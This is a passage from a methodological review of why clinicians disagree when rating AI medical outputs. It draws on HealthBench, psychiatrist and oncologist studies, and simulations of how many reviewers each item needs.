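| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Reducible uncertainty multiplied the odds of physicians disagreeing by 2.55 (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06), while irreducible uncertainty multiplied them by 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25). In another set of tags, physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases when the prompt lacked enough context and 25.8% when it had enough.

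Physicians disagreed on about 1,636 of the 8,526 tagged cases. If the disagreement rate for cases with reducible uncertainty had been 13.2%, there would have been about 500 fewer disagreements, a drop of almost a third. Borgohain and Mariathas stress that the uncertainty tags explain only 3.4% of the variation, but that figure understates the result.

It is less clear whether supplying the missing information would achieve this, because the analysis reports no control for the criterion. The overall split rate across the three rows is 19.2%, the same as for HealthBench's theme on responding under uncertainty, so the tagged cases probably all come from that theme. Responses there earn credit for suitable hedging. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user demands the final cause of a headache and refuses to give any more information.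 One physician could see a refusal to diagnose as appropriate caution, and another as a failure to answer. The disagreement would then be about how a model should behave when information is missing. Supplying the information might end that disagreement or move it to another criterion.

A difference in how often responses pass could also produce the gap. For two physicians with an ICC of 0.365, the expected split rate is

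2 × p × (1 − p) × (1 − 0.365)

where p is the share of verdicts that are "met". If p were 88%, they would split on 13% of cases, and if p were 67%, on 28%. So if models simply did worse when information was missing, the split rate could double without physicians becoming any less consistent. The published results don't give pass rates for the three groups. A cleaner test would add the missing details to the same prompts and have physicians judge the new responses on the same criteria.

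Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a response described the evidence as unsettled, so the result for irreducible uncertainty doesn't show that physicians agree about medically ambiguous cases.

### Two verdicts per case and no repeats

When only two physicians give verdicts and they disagree, there is no majority. Perhaps one physician in ten would dissent, in which case a random pair would disagree 18% of the time, or perhaps the profession is evenly divided, in which case a pair would disagree 50% of the time. These situations need different responses, but a single disagreement isn't enough to distinguish them.

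No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't separate lasting differences of opinion from occasion variance. With repeat verdicts, occasion variance's share of within-case variance could be estimated by dividing the rate at which physicians reverse themselves by the rate at which they disagree with each other. If physicians reversed 10% of their own verdicts, that share would be 0.10 / 0.225, or 44%. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion variance could be 20% to 40% of their residual, which would mean that physicians reverse about 6% to 12% of their verdicts.

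Studies of other medical judgments don't narrow this down much. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that asked surgeons about the same cases at different times. At least a fifth of the answers changed for 12 of the 19 cases. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who re-read breast biopsies after six months repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of cases of atypia, a borderline category. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists scored a tumour marker on two days and matched their own earlier result 95.9% of the time at one cut-off and 91.4% at another.

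### From answers to edges

Severity probably explains little of the disagreement about graphs too, since it explained almost none of the variance in the medical students' accuracy scores. Missing context may also contribute to disagreement about graphs. A reviewer who sees "shortness of breath supports sarcoidosis" without the scan result has to imagine the rest of the patient, and two reviewers may imagine different patients. Showing them the source text would fix that for an extracted graph. An elicited graph isn't based on a particular patient, so the reviewers would need a rule instead, such as one stating whether an edge has to hold for most patients with the disease.

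The HealthBench percentages won't carry over to reviews of reasoning graphs. If two reviewers each rejected 1.6% of edges, as Patel did, they could disagree on at most 3.2% of edges, and only if they never rejected the same one. HealthBench's verdicts are also spread over 34 criteria, whereas reviewers in an edge study may answer the same question thousands of times. If they understand that question differently, the criterion could cause a far larger share of the disagreement than it did in HealthBench.

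## Interviews and adjudication records on why experts disagree

The HealthBench data show how much physicians disagreed but not why, because nobody asked them for their reasons. Jafari and colleagues interviewed three psychiatrists about their reasons, after the three had scored AI replies to mental health messages and agreed poorly. Two other teams recorded what their experts disagreed about and found quite different causes.

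### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues wrote messages from imaginary users, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 replies. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences. Each then independently scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote each one.

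The table shows each psychiatrist's average scores and the ICC for a single psychiatrist.

| Factor | A | B | C | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
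| Actionability | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

The researchers compared topics by measuring how far the three scores for each reply lay from their average. This distance was largest for replies that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602) or support suicidal thoughts (0.598), followed by self-harm (0.566) and delusions (0.564). It was smallest for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) (0.461). Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm.

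The differences between topics are modest. The distance is 0.44 when two psychiatrists give the same score and the third is a point away, and 0.67 when they give three consecutive scores. All ten topics fall between those values. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but each topic had only 36 replies, and comparing topics from opposite ends of a list of ten makes a low p-value more likely.

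### Which end of the harm scale is safe

In the rubric in Jafari and colleagues' appendix, higher scores on the two harm factors mean less potential harm. A 5 for severity means "No foreseeable harm", and a 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. But in their results, they state that higher scores mean more potential harm, and they conclude that Psychiatrist C, who gave the highest harm scores, found the replies both more dangerous and less helpful than the others did.

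The appendix is almost certainly right. The psychiatrists saw its descriptions on screen while they scored, and the methods section also gives 5 as the best score on every factor. All three psychiatrists averaged about 4 or higher on both harm factors. If high scores meant danger, these averages would mean that they expected serious harm from a typical reply.

Psychiatrist C was therefore the most lenient of the three on harm and by far the strictest on boundaries and empathy. In C's view, most replies were safe but inadequate, which fits C's remark in the interview that the harm was often a missed opportunity to guide someone towards help. A single correction for C's severity would widen the disagreement on the harm factors, because it would raise scores that were already the highest.

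### What the psychiatrists said

The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. Psychiatrist A first checked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally gave good scores to replies that could not. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and so could fail a safe reply if it was cold enough to make the user close the chat. Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context and wanted the AI to be explicit about its limits. Jafari and colleagues call these orientations safety-first, engagement-centred and culturally informed. They argue that all three are legitimate, and that an average of the scores reflects no psychiatrist's judgment.

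The interviews are good evidence of what each psychiatrist believes but weaker evidence of why they gave their scores. They took place after all the scoring, and the researchers searched them for explanations of the factors with the most disagreement. The scores only partly fit these explanations. B gave the harshest harm scores, which might be expected from a safety-first reviewer instead. B named empathy and actionability as the most important factors, yet B's averages for all eight factors lie between 3.54 and 3.96. B's scores for empathy and boundaries were also correlated at 0.90, which suggests that one overall impression shaped both.

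Some of the disagreement may have come from missing information. B said that scoring a reply meant imagining the person who would receive it, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

### One rule about disclaimers

The boundaries factor has the lowest ICC and the clearest explanation for the disagreement. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies (92%). In the interview, C said a reply got a high score only if the model had explicitly "reminded the user that they were AI" and not a professional. Psychiatrist A accepted replies that recommended professional help and didn't present themselves as therapy.

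Jafari and colleagues point out that C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A gave a 4 (163 of 170). C also gave a 2 to 89% of the other replies (169 of 190), so C was applying one rule to nearly all the replies rather than disagreeing with A about particular ones.

They also interpret the factor's Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203 as disagreement worse than chance, in which some psychiatrists scored high when others scored low. A difference in severity can produce a negative alpha by itself. Suppose one reviewer scores four graphs 4, 4, 5 and 5, and a stricter reviewer scores them 2, 2, 3 and 3. They put the graphs in the same order and always differ by two points. The squared difference between their scores for the same graph is always 4, while the average squared difference between any two of the eight scores is 2.86. On a scale with equal steps, alpha is then

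1 − 4 / 2.86 = −0.40

The same scores would give a perfect consistency ICC of 1. Alpha is negative because shuffling the scores would sometimes pair two from the same reviewer, which are closer together than scores from different reviewers.

The boundaries scores seem to follow this pattern. A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5, so A and C could match on at most 28 replies. The ICC for the factor is tiny but above zero (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.123). It would have been negative if the psychiatrists had tended to rank the replies in opposite orders.

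### A conflict of values or an unclear rubric

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement over boundaries is a conflict of values that further calibration could not resolve. The psychiatrists did give reasons of principle. Psychiatrist C argued that a model can't know how isolated a user is or what help they can get, so it should always state what it is. Psychiatrist A judged each reply by what an AI can reasonably do in a single message.

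But the rubric was ambiguous about the most important case, a reply that doesn't say it comes from an AI, makes no diagnosis and tells the user to see a doctor. Such a reply fits the first half of level 2 ("No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans") and the second half of level 4 ("Clear role statement; recommends professional care when warranted"). C scored these replies by the missing disclaimer, and A scored them by the referral.

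A clearer form could have separate questions on whether the reply states that it comes from an AI, whether it recommends professional help and whether it oversteps into diagnosis. A and C would probably give nearly the same answers, because they can check all three in the text. They would still disagree about how many points to deduct for a missing disclaimer. Whoever runs the evaluation could decide that once, instead of leaving each psychiatrist to decide it 360 times. The conflict of values is probably real, but it need not make the scores unreliable.

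*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested a rubric with an explicit rule of this kind. It lists failing to remind the user that the chatbot is an AI as "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause harm. Six clinicians trained on a 30-item form, and three of them rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. Alpha was 0.77, and all three clinicians agreed on 336 of 450 ratings.

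The comparison is only suggestive. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the rubric, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. If a clinician found no sign of suicide risk in a conversation, the other four ratings were automatically "not relevant", which made agreement easier. The alpha also pools all five aspects, so it doesn't isolate the rule about AI status.

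A better rule for disclaimers would also fix the disagreement on only one of the eight factors the psychiatrists scored. On the other seven, the ICC for one psychiatrist was below 0.30. Some of those values may be low because most replies scored well, but C's average for empathy was 1.25 points below A's, and no single rule explains that gap.

Reviewers may set different thresholds for reasons other than a difference in philosophy. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians used the same criterion to judge whether 50 AI answers showed appropriate uncertainty. One accepted 52% and the other 70%, with a kappa of 0.47. These figures imply that they disagreed on 13 answers, 11 of which the more lenient clinician accepted. This one-sided split suggests that their thresholds differed, but it doesn't show whether the difference came from a principle, a habit or an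 ambiguous word in the criterion.

### What oncologists disagreed about in patient records

Adjudication records show a different mix of causes. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) had four oncologists answer 500 questions about 100 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Two oncologists answered each question from the patient's records. They were writing reference answers for testing an AI system, so they didn't score any AI output.

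The two oncologists' answers matched for 326 questions. A senior haematologist settled another 143 and classified the reasons for the mismatch. The remaining 31 had no usable answer, mostly because both oncologists abstained.

| Reason for the mismatch | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable answers | 56 | 39.2% |
| Error or omission that would not change a decision | 52 | 36.4% |
| Different conclusions that would change the patient's management | 12 | 8.4% |
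| Ambiguous question or record | 10 | 7.0% |
| One oncologist abstained | 8 | 5.6% |
| Both correct, at different levels of detail | 5 | 3.5% |

In 61 of the 143 cases, both oncologists were right and differed only in wording or detail. Another 52 involved a minor error, which may often have been a slip. Only 12 of the 500 questions (2.4%) produced a disagreement that mattered for the patient.

Disagreement rates alone don't show how often disagreements are clinically significant. The AI system's answers were wrong for 12.2% of the questions with a reference answer, and the oncologists had substantive disagreements on 13.6%. But 58% of the system's errors were clinically significant, compared with 19% of the oncologists' disagreements.

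One senior haematologist, who had also drafted the questions and trained the oncologists, classified the disagreements alone. A second oncologist reclassified 46 of the AI system's mismatches using similar categories and agreed fairly well (kappa 0.667), but nobody repeated the classification of the oncologists' own disagreements.

The difference in tasks also explains much of the contrast with the psychiatrists. An adjudicator can usually look up an answer in a patient's record, but can't look up how much empathy a reply should show. Even within the myeloma study, raw agreement fell from 83% on questions that needed a single record to 61% on those that required applying several criteria across many documents.

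Reviewers of reasoning graphs would rarely give interchangeable answers if they only accepted or rejected edges from a fixed list. The problem would return if they wrote in missing edges themselves, since one might write "breathlessness" and another "dyspnoea".

### Applying a definition or following one's own practice

In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked two oncologists to label each treatment recommendation in 50 invented lung cancer cases as supported, partially supported, unsupported or lacking sufficient information. The oncologists also wrote their reasoning for every case, which is better evidence than an interview held after all the scoring.

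The experts disagreed on 16 of 50 cases (32%), with a kappa of 0.553. Fifteen of these disagreements were about whether there was enough information or which treatment was best. The disagreement rate is probably higher than it would be for ordinary cases, because the researchers deliberately included many hard ones, including 30 on which AI systems had disagreed.

In seven of the 16 disagreements, the case description lacked details such as the patient's general fitness or earlier treatment. Oncologist A followed the study's definition, which counted such gaps as "insufficient information". Oncologist B thought the genetic evidence was enough to judge the treatment. If B had followed the definition in those seven cases, raw agreement would have risen from 68% to 82%.

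Three more disagreements were about crizotinib, an approved drug for lung cancers with a change in the ROS1 gene. The oncologists differed over whether approval was enough for "supported" or the drug also had to be the best available choice. Two others were about patients in poor general condition. One oncologist thought they always needed further review, while the other considered how well patients tolerate the particular drug.

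Oncologist A matched the study's own label in all 50 cases, so an expert can apply strict definitions consistently. Oncologist B had the same definitions but matched only one of the ten "insufficient information" labels. A written rule is therefore not enough if a reviewer follows their usual approach instead. The psychiatrists might also have kept to their usual approach if given a clearer rule about disclaimers, but practice cases without disclaimers would have revealed the problem before scoring began.

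### A gastroenterologist outside the specialty

Limited expertise can look like disagreement too. When Won and colleagues asked three physicians which of two simulated patient replies was more realistic, a gastroenterologist marked 22 of 41 pairs as "comparable". Most of those 22 were outside gastroenterology, and the physician explained that it was hard to judge what patients with breathing or circulation problems are typically like after many years without seeing any.

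Won and colleagues found that AC1 rose from 0.06 to 0.48 when they kept only the 19 pairs on which the gastroenterologist expressed a preference. They conclude that the physicians' disagreement came from limited confidence outside their specialties rather than a real conflict about realism.

The agreement between pairs of physicians doesn't support that conclusion well:

| Physicians compared | All 41 pairs | The 19 pairs |
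|---|---|---|
| Gastroenterologist and second physician | 34.1% | 68.4% |
| Gastroenterologist and third physician | 29.3% | 63.2% |
| Second and third physicians | 41.5% | 42.1% |

The other two physicians agreed no better on the 19 pairs than on all 41, so their disagreement had another source. Chance is enough to explain the rise in the first two rows. On the 19 pairs, the gastroenterologist preferred the researchers' simulator 18 times and the second physician preferred it 14 times. Two people choosing at random at those rates would agree on about 70% of pairs, slightly more than these two did.

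The gastroenterologist's explanation is still useful for designing a form. "Comparable" could mean that the two replies were equally realistic or that the physician couldn't tell. A separate option such as "outside my expertise" would distinguish these two meanings, and a researcher could then send the pairs marked that way to another specialist.

### Causes sorted by remedy

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) lists four main sources of inconsistency among clinical experts: insufficient information, limited expertise, slips and subjectivity. The first category covers both poor data and unclear guidelines, but these need different remedies, because more details about the patient, such as a missing test result, won't clarify a vague rule.

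Work on labelling text supports treating unclear rules as a separate source of disagreement. In *CoMAGC*, annotators labelled statements about how genes relate to cancer, which is similar to judging edges in a graph. Revising the guidelines greatly reduced disagreements caused by an unrefined labelling scheme or by annotators' use of background knowledge. Simple mistakes, such as misclicks and misread sentences, still accounted for 48% of the disagreements over one type of label and 69% of those over another.

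Missing information and limited expertise can also contribute to the same error. *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* describes an annotator who read "MVT" as a multivitamin when it stood for a combination of three cancer drugs. A cancer specialist might have recognised the abbreviation, and a longer extract might have let the annotator work it out.

With unclear rules as a separate category, there are five causes, each with its own remedy.

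| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Psychiatrists imagine different users behind the same message | Supply the details, or state what reviewers should assume |
| Unclear rule | A reply with a referral but no disclaimer fits two levels of the rubric | Define the case, or split it into separate questions |
| Limited expertise | A gastroenterologist judges patients with breathing problems | Match items to specialties, and let reviewers decline an item |
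| Differing values | Psychiatrists disagree about how serious a missing disclaimer is | Choose a standard openly, or report the different views separately |
| Slips | An oncologist overlooks an entry in a patient's record | Have reviewers recheck the items on which they disagree |

Some disagreements have more than one possible remedy. In the seven lung cancer cases with missing details, the researchers could have supplied the details, which would have helped show whether the oncologists agree about treatment. Or they could have made sure that both oncologists followed the definition, which would have helped show whether they can apply the label.

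Researchers can often identify the cause of a disagreement by returning disputed items to the reviewers in stages. Some reviewers will correct a slip when they look again, and others will change their score once they have the missing details or a clearer rule. If two reviewers with suitable expertise still disagree but agree about what the text contains, the most likely explanation is a difference in values. The psychiatrists never rescored the replies, so it is unknown how much of the 1.69-point gap on boundaries would remain under an explicit rule about disclaimers.

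## Simulations of how many reviewers each item needs

A team that has 120 reviews to assign could score 120 graphs once each, 60 graphs twice or 40 graphs three times. Reviewing a graph again makes its score more reliable, as the Spearman–Brown formula describes, but leaves one fewer review for new graphs. The best plan depends on what the team wants to learn.

### Three ways to spend 120 reviews

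Suppose the team wants a model's average score over all the graphs it might produce. With N graphs and K reviewers per graph, the average in the sample has this variance:

variance of the average = item variance / N + residual variance / (NK)

The item term shrinks only when the team adds graphs, because another review doesn't change how good a graph is. The residual term depends on the total number of reviews, which is 120 in every plan. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had an ICC of about 0.27 for one reviewer, so if a single score has a variance of 1, the item variance is 0.27 and the residual variance is 0.73.

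| Plan | Item term | Residual term | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 graphs, one review each | 0.0023 | 0.0061 | 0.0083 |
| 60 graphs, two reviews each | 0.0045 | 0.0061 | 0.0106 |
| 40 graphs, three reviews each | 0.0068 | 0.0061 | 0.0128 |

Scoring more graphs once each gives the most precise average. To match that precision, the team would need about 152 reviews at two per graph, or 185 at three.

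With a fixed total number of reviews, giving each graph K reviews instead of one multiplies the variance by 1 + (K − 1) × ICC. Double reviewing therefore raises the variance by 27% here, but would raise it by only 16% with the medical students' ICC of 0.16 for accuracy. The increase is smallest when reviewers agree least, because a second review of the same graph then adds nearly as much information as a review of a new one.

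### Assumptions behind the formula

The formula treats every review as an independent draw, which requires enough different reviewers, because adding graphs doesn't reduce the effect of one reviewer's severity. Suppose 0.10 of the 0.73 is reviewer severity. These are the variances for a small team:

| Who scores what | Variance of the average |
|---|---|
| One reviewer scores 120 graphs | 0.108 |
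| Three reviewers score 40 different graphs each | 0.041 |
| Three reviewers all score the same 40 graphs | 0.045 |

Going from one reviewer to three cuts the variance by more than half, while using 120 graphs instead of 40 changes it by only about a tenth.

The formula also leaves out the cost of preparing a graph. If writing a case and producing its graph costs as much as one review, a budget of 120 units covers 60 graphs with one review each or 40 graphs with two. The variance is 0.0167 with one review per graph and 0.0159 with two, so two reviews are slightly better.

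The formula also assumes that the graphs are a random sample from a larger set. If a team cares only about 40 particular graphs, only extra reviews of those graphs can make the average more precise.

### Models that have to match people's ratings

Some simulations seem to contradict the formula. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) conclude in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even 5 to 10 responses per item are too few for many ways of comparing two models.

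The simulator was fitted to seven datasets, most with three to six ratings per item. The items were mainly social media posts rated for toxicity, offensiveness or hate speech, along with product reviews and chatbot conversations. Most raters were not experts in any field comparable to medicine.

For each item, the simulator draws an average rating and a spread, then draws K human ratings from the distribution they define. Model A's K ratings come from the same distribution, so A imitates the human raters perfectly. Model B's ratings come from a distribution whose average is shifted by a random amount. The researchers then checked how many items and ratings a statistical test needed to detect that A was better, usually over 10,000 repetitions.

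One of their metrics, mean absolute error, is the average distance between a model's mean rating for an item and the human mean for that item. With 1,000 items, detecting the difference between models took at least 25 raters per item. The total number of ratings needed depended heavily on how different the models were. For the toxicity data, the smallest sufficient total fell from 10,000 ratings to 2,000 to 500 as the maximum shift rose from 0.05 to 0.1 to 0.2.

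The conflict with the formula disappears once the metric is taken into account. The formula concerns an average over all items, in which high and low errors cancel. Mean absolute error measures a distance for each item before averaging, and random error makes every distance look larger. Suppose single ratings vary around an item's true average with a standard deviation of 1, and model B is always 0.5 too high. If the people and both models each give K normally distributed ratings, the expected errors are:

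| Ratings per item (K) | Model A's apparent error | Model B's apparent error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.20 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 25 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

With one rating per item, the ideal model looks almost as bad as the faulty one. Extra ratings per item widen the gap between the two models, which doesn't happen with a plain average. At a fixed budget, the gap is more than five times as large in the bottom row as in the top row, while its random error less than doubles.

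The result is less clear for "Wins", a metric that counts the items on which one model is closer to the human mean than the other. Homan and colleagues conclude that Wins works best with more items and fewer ratings per item. But in their tables, when the maximum shift was 0.1, the best result for Wins came at 100 ratings per item in six of the seven datasets. Wins needed fewer ratings per item than mean absolute error only in some datasets, mostly when the models differed more.

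A clinician who scores a reasoning graph judges the model's output directly, so there is usually no human average for the model to match. In that case, the budget formula is the better guide. Homan and colleagues suggest adapting their simulator to such cases by modelling the ratings each model's outputs receive, which would also require a different metric.

### Majority labels and the spread of opinion

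In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the simulator from numerical ratings to categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic". They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels, with 1 to 500 labels per item.

They measured accuracy by checking whether a model's most common label for each item matched the most common human label. They also measured total variation, which adds up the differences between the human and model shares for each label. If 70% of people label a comment toxic and a model does so in 90% of its answers, the shares differ by 0.2 for "toxic" and 0.2 for "not toxic", so the total variation is 0.4.

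The best plan differs between the two metrics. In one simulation based on the toxicity data, the researchers divided 2,500 labels in several ways and recorded how often the ideal model scored better than the faulty one.

| Comments × labels per comment | Ideal model ahead on accuracy | Ideal model ahead on total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 × 1 | 86% | 86% |
| 500 × 5 | 70% | 78% |
| 250 × 10 | 65% | 77% |
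| 100 × 25 | 56% | 77% |
| 25 × 100 | 41% | 82% |
| 10 × 250 | 23% | 87% |

Accuracy gets worse at distinguishing models with more labels per comment because a majority vote can hide a small difference between them. Suppose 80% of people call a comment toxic, the ideal model calls it toxic 80% of the time, and the faulty model does so 70% of the time. With a single label from each, the ideal model matches the human label 68% of the time and the faulty one 62%. With 100 labels from each, both models' majority labels almost always match the human majority. The models also often tie when there are only ten comments.

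Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarise this work as showing that one, three or five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. The table supports a narrower conclusion, because for total variation, 250 labels per comment did only slightly better than one, and the plans in between did worse than either.

Some of the best-performing plans used very few items. When the difference between the models was larger, Pandita and colleagues found that total variation needed only 1,000 labels for the toxicity data, at 120 labels per comment, or about eight comments. For one set of job-related tweets, the best plan used 250 labels at 240 per tweet, which is enough for only one tweet.

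Such small samples can work in the simulator because the faulty model's errors come from the same distribution on every item. A real model may reason well about lung disease and badly about kidney disease, and eight cases could easily miss that weakness. The researchers also didn't test their recommended plans on newly collected ratings.

Spreading labels across many items can also work better when the aim is to predict a panel's opinions. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), a study of emotion labels, compared giving a few labels to many items with giving many labels to a few. Spreading the labels did better at all 15 budgets tested, and significantly better at 14. Extra labels on the same item helped, but with diminishing returns. In one dataset, one extra label reduced the prediction error by 0.583 and the next by only 0.221.

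### Keeping track of who gave each rating

These simulators draw each response independently, as if a new person had rated every item. In practice, one person usually rates many items, and a harsh rater affects all of them. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured this effect by resampling real ratings with and without the raters' identities.

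In one of their datasets, the same 123 people rated all 350 chatbot conversations for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when the researchers drew raters separately for each conversation and 0.045 when they kept the same raters across conversations. When the difference between the models was smaller, accuracy reached significance at 25,000 ratings if they drew raters separately, but not even at 50,000 if they kept the same raters.

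In the toxicity data, the same raters rated all 20 comments in a batch. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings required from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 for mean absolute error. Reviews have the same structure when a team divides its graphs into packs and gives each pack to different clinicians, so the numbers of packs and clinicians matter as well as the number of reviews.

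Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item, but their data provide limited evidence for large panels. Each toxicity comment had only five raters, so a simulated panel of 40 repeats those five people's labels and can't show how 35 more people would have rated the comment.

### Translators, exam raters and physicians

Professional translators resemble clinicians more than most raters in the simulations do, because both apply specialist knowledge to long texts. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, had translators mark the errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 machine translation systems for German and 13 for Chinese. Three translators marked every translation. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings.

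The simulations measured how often a repeat study would confirm the ranking of systems. A repeat counted as a success only if every significant difference between two systems in one study went in the same direction in the other. At a fixed budget, rating n documents once each gave consistently more stable results than rating n/2 documents twice each.

The translators' agreement helps explain this result. For the Chinese translations, the rank correlation between two translators' orderings of the systems averaged only 0.29 on a single document, but it was 0.85 over all the documents they had both rated. Much of their disagreement about individual documents cancelled out.

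For German, having the same translator rate every system's translation of a document roughly doubled stability, compared with assigning translations without restriction. This applies the crossed design to each document, so it also keeps a translator's unusual strictness about that document from affecting comparisons between systems.

Riley and colleagues caution that they studied only rankings and had at most three ratings per translation. They could therefore compare one rating per translation with two, but couldn't test panels as large as those in the simulations.

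Research on essay marking shows why single reviews should come from different people. In Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, two experienced exam raters scored four Chinese essays by each of 30 students. A student here corresponds to a model, and an essay to one of its graphs. The published variances give these reliabilities for eight ratings per student:

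| Design | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Eight essays, all scored by one rater | 0.82 |
| Four essays, each scored by the same two raters | 0.81 |
| Two essays, each scored by the same four raters | 0.75 |
| Eight essays, each scored by a different rater | 0.89 |

The last row assumes that each essay task has its own rater, who scores every student on that task. A rater's particular reaction to one student then affects only one of that student's eight essays. When one rater scores all eight, that reaction affects every score, which removes most of the benefit of extra essays.

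A projection for practising physicians also supports adding cases rather than raters. In *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, ten simulated anaesthesia scenarios with one rater each gave a reliability of 0.61, and 20 scenarios with two raters each gave 0.76. Doubling the scenarios alone would raise reliability from 0.61 to 0.76 by the Spearman–Brown formula, so the second rater added almost nothing.

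### Matching the plan to the aim

The evidence supports estimating a model's average score from one review per graph, with the graphs divided among as many qualified reviewers as possible. This works even when agreement between reviewers is poor, provided they don't all make the same mistake. Having a single physician check every graph, as Patel did, also requires only one review per graph, but it makes the average depend on that physician's standards.

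Ranking models requires the same broad sample of cases, but each reviewer should also score every model's graph for a given case, without knowing which model produced each graph. With two models, 120 reviews would cover 60 cases. The translation study is the most relevant evidence here because its raters were experts, although translation errors may be easier to identify than errors in clinical reasoning.

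Judging a particular graph requires several reviewers for that graph. If a hospital wants to know whether a graph is safe to use in teaching, scores for other graphs can't replace second opinions on this one. But the number of reviewers needed may be impractical. At the psychiatrists' level of agreement, a reliability of 0.80 takes 11 reviewers. In *Development of a reliable surgical quality assurance tool for gastrectomy*, three assessors who scored photographs of stomach operations reached a reliability of 0.557, and reaching 0.8 was projected to take 13. For a single important graph, finding out why reviewers disagree may be more useful than averaging that many scores.

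Measuring disagreement requires at least two reviews per graph, and a moderate number of reviewers per graph is enough to estimate an overall ICC. If the true ICC is 0.27 and a team has 120 reviews, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.12 with 60 graphs scored twice and 0.10 with 30 graphs scored four times. Both estimates are imprecise, and using more than four reviewers per graph does not improve them if the total stays at 120 reviews.

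Measuring how divided experts are about a specific edge takes far more reviewers. If the profession is evenly split, the estimated share who accept the edge has a standard error of about 16 percentage points with ten reviewers and 5 with 100. A team testing whether a model reproduces this spread of opinion needs large panels for the same reason, and this is the situation Homan and colleagues simulated.

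A team that wants to estimate the average score and also check agreement between reviewers could split 120 reviews by scoring 80 graphs once and another 20 twice. The variance of the average would be 0.0093, only slightly above the 0.0083 for 120 single reviews. Twenty pairs of scores are too few to estimate the ICC precisely, but they could reveal a large misunderstanding, such as two reviewers applying opposite rules about whether a risk factor counts as a cause.

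## Experiments on scoring forms and reviewer training

A better form or a training session might prevent a misunderstanding like that before scoring begins. Most controlled tests of these remedies involve clinicians scoring written answers or trainees' consultations, so they provide only indirect evidence about reasoning graphs.

### Whole answers against single sentences

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared two scoring forms on the same 300 answers. Each of 100 questions from users of an online health service had three answers, one each from physicians, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians scored the answers in two groups of three, with 50 questions per group. On one form, they scored the answer as a whole. On the other, they scored up to six randomly chosen sentences, which were highlighted in the full answer so that each could be judged in context. They alternated between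 the forms in blocks.

On both forms, reviewers used a five-point scale, from "disagree" to "agree", to rate whether the text was correct, addressed the question and communicated risks. Before measuring agreement, Bologna and colleagues merged the five points into three (disagree, neutral and agree). They also combined each answer's sentence scores into one yes/no verdict per criterion. One incorrect sentence made the whole answer incorrect, but an answer needed only one relevant sentence to count as relevant and one sentence about risks to count as communicating them.

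The table shows agreement measured by Randolph's kappa. The two sentence-based figures are matched to their methods on the assumption that the paper gives them in the order it introduces the methods.

| Quality | Whole answer | Each sentence | Sentences combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

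Sentence scoring raised agreement on correctness, lowered it sharply on relevance and made no clear difference for risks. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a physician can check a factual claim within one sentence, but relevance depends on several parts of the text, and no single sentence shows that a warning is missing. One physician called the highlighted text "kind of tricky" because scoring it still required the context.

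### How much of the gain comes from the coefficient

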